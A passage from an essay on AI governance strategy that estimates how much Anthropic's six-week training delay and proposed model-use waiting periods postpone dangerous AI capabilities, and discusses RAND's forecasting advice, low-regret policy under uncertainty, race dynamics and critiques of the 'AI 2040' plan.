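A model can be less accurate when it is used to identify what to measure than when it is used to predict a number or the direction of an effect. Mistakes in a list of things to measure also do little harm, since the worst result is usually a wasted measurement. Models that give different answers about whether restraint can last still show that it matters how quickly a rival would notice cheating. But the list can be incomplete. Eth and Davidson's equation leaves out experiments, so a strategist would not learn from it to measure how much computing power experiments need.

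### How much time a six-week delay buys

Amodei described Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining its next model as "very substantial". A day later, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gave the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. Amodei was comparing six weeks with the few months that usually separate the leading American companies, while Lifland was asking how much later the dangerous capabilities would arrive.

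In the project's model, AI continues to speed up AI research when a pretraining run is late, because researchers and their AI assistants can keep improving the models they already have. If all research stopped for 42 days, later milestones would slip by about 42 days, or slightly less because new chips would keep arriving. The estimated delay from the late pretraining run is 5 to 7 per cent of that, or about two to three days.

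A much simpler calculation than the project's shows what such a figure depends on. Suppose the next base model would make research *g* times as fast as it would otherwise be, and that it arrives 42 days late. In those 42 days, researchers do 42 days' work at the old speed instead of 42 × *g*. Making up the difference at the new speed takes

42 × (1 − 1/*g*) days.

| How much the next base model speeds up research | Time lost |
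|---|---|
| **5%** | 2 days |
| **8%** | 3 days |
| **25%** | 8 days |
| **50%** | 14 days |
| **100%** | 21 days |

A delay of two to three days therefore corresponds to a base model that would add only 5 to 8 per cent to the speed of research, beyond what Anthropic could gain by improving its existing models. The figure depends on this and several other assumptions, and the evidence for them is uneven.

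| Assumption | Support |
|---|---|
| **Research continues during the delay** | Good, since Anthropic postponed a training run and not its research |
| **The delay lasts six weeks** | Fair, though Anthropic said "at least" six |
| **A new base model adds little that further training could not** | Some, since OpenAI's o3 was far more capable than GPT-4o with almost the same pretraining loss |
| **The model has the strength of the feedback loop about right** | Weak, since it gave less than a 4 per cent chance to the speed-up found in November |
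| **No other developer gets there first** | Weak, since the leading companies are close together |

The last assumption could reduce the figure to zero. If a competitor that hasn't waited builds the world's first dangerous system, Anthropic's delay does not postpone it. The third assumption could raise the figure a good deal, because new base models sometimes have abilities that nobody expected.

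Some weaker conclusions hold even if the model's estimate is badly wrong. As long as nothing else changes, a six-week delay in one input can't postpone the danger by much more than six weeks. Amodei had argued in September that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Someone who wants that much time can conclude that this delay is far too short, whether it postpones the danger by two days or 20.

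Amodei wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. The ranking of this wait against his other proposal is also more reliable than the estimates behind it. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much the wait would delay superintelligence (ASI), while Lifland's figures are for two earlier milestones.

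| Wait before each new model helps with research | AI can replace AI researchers | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **14 days** | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| **60 days** | About 2 months later | About 3.5 months later | 126 days later |

Lifland gives ranges for waits of 60 to 90 days, and the table uses the lower end of each. The effect can be longer than the wait because every model in the chain joins the research late. It is limited because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of figures come from the same model, so neither is independent evidence for the other. Lifland assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which he calls generous.

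By the simple formula, the six-week delay would set research back as much as the two weeks in the top row only if the next base model made research 50 per cent faster. If new models were that helpful, waiting to use each one would also set research back more. A strategist can therefore reasonably prefer a permanent waiting period to a single late training run without trusting any of these dates.

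### What the estimate leaves out

Other companies may copy Anthropic. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, OpenAI did so when it agreed to let in independent evaluators after Amodei's September essay. But if every company copied only the late training run, the model would still give a delay of days. Anthropic's example would be worth much more if they copied the waiting period, because the delay could then be months. The delay could also be months if Congress imposed the waiting period.

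Companies can also copy each other's carelessness. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) points out that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic stays near the frontier partly so that others will follow its example, and that staying there also pushes them to go faster.

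Chinese developers may lose time too. ChinaTalk reckons that if they gain about six months from following American models, and American companies hold finished models back for an extra six months, the gap might hardly change. A delayed training run has this effect only if it delays a release. But Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic is holding back general release of some newer models, and the figure of two to three days does not include that delay.

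The estimate also counts days but leaves out what anyone does with them. If Anthropic spends six weeks making its models harder to steal, the world may be safer even if dangerous capabilities arrive on the same date. So the figure is a fair answer to critics who think the training delay alone gained a lot of time, but a poor measure of whether Anthropic was right to delay.

### RAND's advice on using forecasts

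In an April 2026 RAND review of AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues say they think decision-makers should ask how to prepare for a range of futures instead of when AGI will arrive. They find gaps at every stage of forecasting. For example, tests of AI quickly become less useful. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4 about 86 per cent in 2023. The leading models' scores then became so close that the exam barely distinguished between them. GPT-4 also correctly guessed a deleted answer option 57 per cent of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the questions in training.

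The choice of question matters as well. The 2047 median mentioned earlier was for machines that outperform people at every task, but the same survey put the full automation of labour at 2116. An analysis of 95 older predictions could not distinguish the experts' from anyone else's. Sarma and colleagues therefore put little trust in specific dates, though they regard the general shift towards earlier ones as a robust signal. They want independent teams to try to break the influential models, and they want forecasters to be independent of the companies whose future they predict. (As they disclose, language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did most of the drafting of the review.)

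Their principles for strategy follow from this. Governments should take the shift towards earlier dates seriously without waiting for experts to agree, and should favour investments that pay off in any scenario, such as technical staff and the ability to test AI systems. They should also match each policy to its own kind of evidence:

- Security measures should respond when somebody demonstrates a dangerous capability, before anyone deploys it.
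- Support for research and training should continue whatever the forecasts.
- Help for displaced workers can follow observed job losses, but governments have to set up the programmes years earlier.

Sarma and colleagues distinguish triggers for reconsidering a whole strategy from triggers for a particular policy. For example, if AI did more than half of AI research, planners should revisit every assumption that depends on slow progress. But they advise against tripwires that set off a response automatically, because thresholds are hard to define in advance and AI has already passed several remarkable ones without much change in policy.

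That record could equally be an argument for tripwires, since officials can easily ignore a trigger that only starts a discussion. A trigger also has to leave enough time to act. If setting up an inspectorate takes two years and takeoff lasts one, waiting for a demonstrated capability leaves too little time. Sarma and colleagues accept that many of their preparations would come too late on the shortest timelines. Even advice meant to work in any scenario therefore depends on the speed of takeoff.

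### Acting when the models disagree

Suppose a government has one model in which takeoff is fast and another in which it is slow. The government can halt AI research now, carry on as before, or prepare by building up inspectors, tests and emergency powers. The losses below are invented.

| Policy | Loss if takeoff is fast | Loss if takeoff is slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Halt now** | 10 | 40 |
| **Prepare** | 30 | 10 |
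| **Carry on** | 90 | 0 |

If the government knew which model was right, preparing would never be the best policy, but its worst result is less bad than the worst result of either other policy. It also has the lowest expected loss for anyone who puts the chance of a fast takeoff between about 14 and 60 per cent. People with very different forecasts can therefore agree on it, which is the best argument for measures that do tolerably well under several models.

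Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, apply this reasoning to the automation of AI research. They are unsure how much it will speed up progress, so they look for measures that would have few downsides or bring clear benefits even if the danger never appeared. Their other criteria include not putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose a military counterpart in which the United States would make its own AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win or slow a race to AGI. *Radical Optionality* adds that good institutions take a long time to build, so a government that waits for the uncertainty to clear may start too late.

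The case for backing the most credible model is that moderate measures may reduce the risk only moderately. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible. If he is right, a list of easy measures would mainly make people feel prepared. In the table, someone who puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 80 per cent should halt now. A strategist also cannot hedge against every model, because a determined critic can invent one in which a given policy ends badly.

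Whether a measure counts as low-regret also depends on which models the planner consults. Fist and colleagues' low-regret measures include extending the American lead over China to gain time and bargaining power. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a lead makes a mutual pause certain if losing control would be bad enough, but if it would be less bad, a lead can make the weaker state race where equal states could both have paused.

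A government can sensibly begin with the measures that do tolerably well in every model, especially those that would show which model is right. But it should also decide in advance what evidence would justify a more drastic step, or hedging will become an excuse for never taking one. Mowshowitz offers a useful test in *Quickly, There's No Time*. A good plan does not rely on the crucial events coming after 2027, but still works if they do.

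### Models that change what they describe

Governments can read the models that describe them, and may change their behaviour as a result. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could be dangerous whether or not anyone was racing, because it could encourage haste over safety and make cooperation harder.

The stag hunt shows how this could happen. With the payoffs given earlier, a player should cooperate only if the other is more than 75 per cent likely to do so. Suppose two governments each think the other is 80 per cent likely to cooperate, so neither races. An adviser then publishes a model in which racing is inevitable, and each government lowers its estimate to 70 per cent. Both now race, and the adviser appears to have been right.

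In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, the same publication would change nothing, because each side would have raced anyway. Talk of a race therefore does the most damage where cooperation could have worked. Since both governments end up racing in either case, an observer could not easily tell afterwards whether the model had described the race or caused it.

Qian finds something like this fear in Washington. She argues that people anxious about losing to China mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements, and that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI. Alberto reports that President Trump replied to Amodei's September essay by saying "whoever wins AI wins", while China's *Global Times* called the essay's proposal an attempt to hold China back. This is good evidence that leaders think in terms of a race, but not that they got the idea from modellers,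 since great powers had reasons to compete before anyone wrote an AI race model.

A forecast's influence can also be useful. Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target that companies used to coordinate their plans. Gordon Moore called it more or less self-fulfilling. A warning can instead persuade people to prevent what it predicts.

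Advisers shouldn't hide a race model, since a government whose rival will race needs to know. They can reduce the harm of sharing it by stating the condition along with the conclusion. A government told to "race if you think the other side is less than 75 per cent likely to hold back" has a reason to find out what its rival intends, which it would lack if told only "you are in a race".

### What a plan may take for granted

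In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a plan for avoiding the outcome it had warned about in *AI 2027*. The plan describes how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls it a recommendation, not a prediction, but considers it "plausible enough to aim for". Axios' *First look* (2026) summarises the reasoning as a belief that people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

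Semafor's *View* compares the plan to a fairy tale because it needs world leaders to put aside politics and greed. This objection is less damaging than it sounds, because an adviser may assume that the person advised will follow the advice, just as a doctor assumes that a patient will take the pills. But an adviser to Washington can't assume that Beijing will agree. If it doesn't, Lifland's fallback is for the United States to resume development as slowly as it can without losing to China, and to try to slow China down.

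A consultant whom the project paid to criticise the plan raised deeper objections. Readers can't tell whether the authors want some parts of the plan, such as people handing control to AI systems in 2040, or merely consider them realistic. The plan is also optimistic about leaders signing a demanding treaty but pessimistic about their trust in each other. The critic expects AI to cause so much political trouble at home that both governments will become cautious anyway, and worries that treating rivalry as the default makes rivalry more likely. The critic also thinks the plan assumes a sharp takeoff too readily, since AI's effects on the world have so far lagged well behind its test scores.

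Nobody can choose how sharp takeoff will be, so a plan needs either evidence about it or a version that works if takeoff is gradual. METR found at Anthropic that AI is already speeding up AI research. This supports the direction the project predicts, but not how far it expects the acceleration to go. The plan needs only a high enough chance of a fast takeoff to justify the downsides of a slowdown.

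Distrust is different because governments can reduce it. The critic is right that a plan shouldn't present it as permanent, but the project is right to design for it. Inspections protect a government whose rival would cheat, and they also give two governments that would both prefer to hold back enough confidence to do so. If the critic's more hopeful view is correct, governments will have spent some money and given up some secrecy on inspections, but if he is wrong, a treaty without them could fail badly.

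The plan's dates are the hardest part to defend because, as numbers, they need a closer resemblance to the real world than anything else in it. Four months after publishing the plan, the project's forecasters expected AI to be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027 if nobody slowed down. A treaty based on the date 2040 would have to be changed as such forecasts moved earlier or later. It would be better to make each further step depend on what researchers can show about the safety of the systems they already have.
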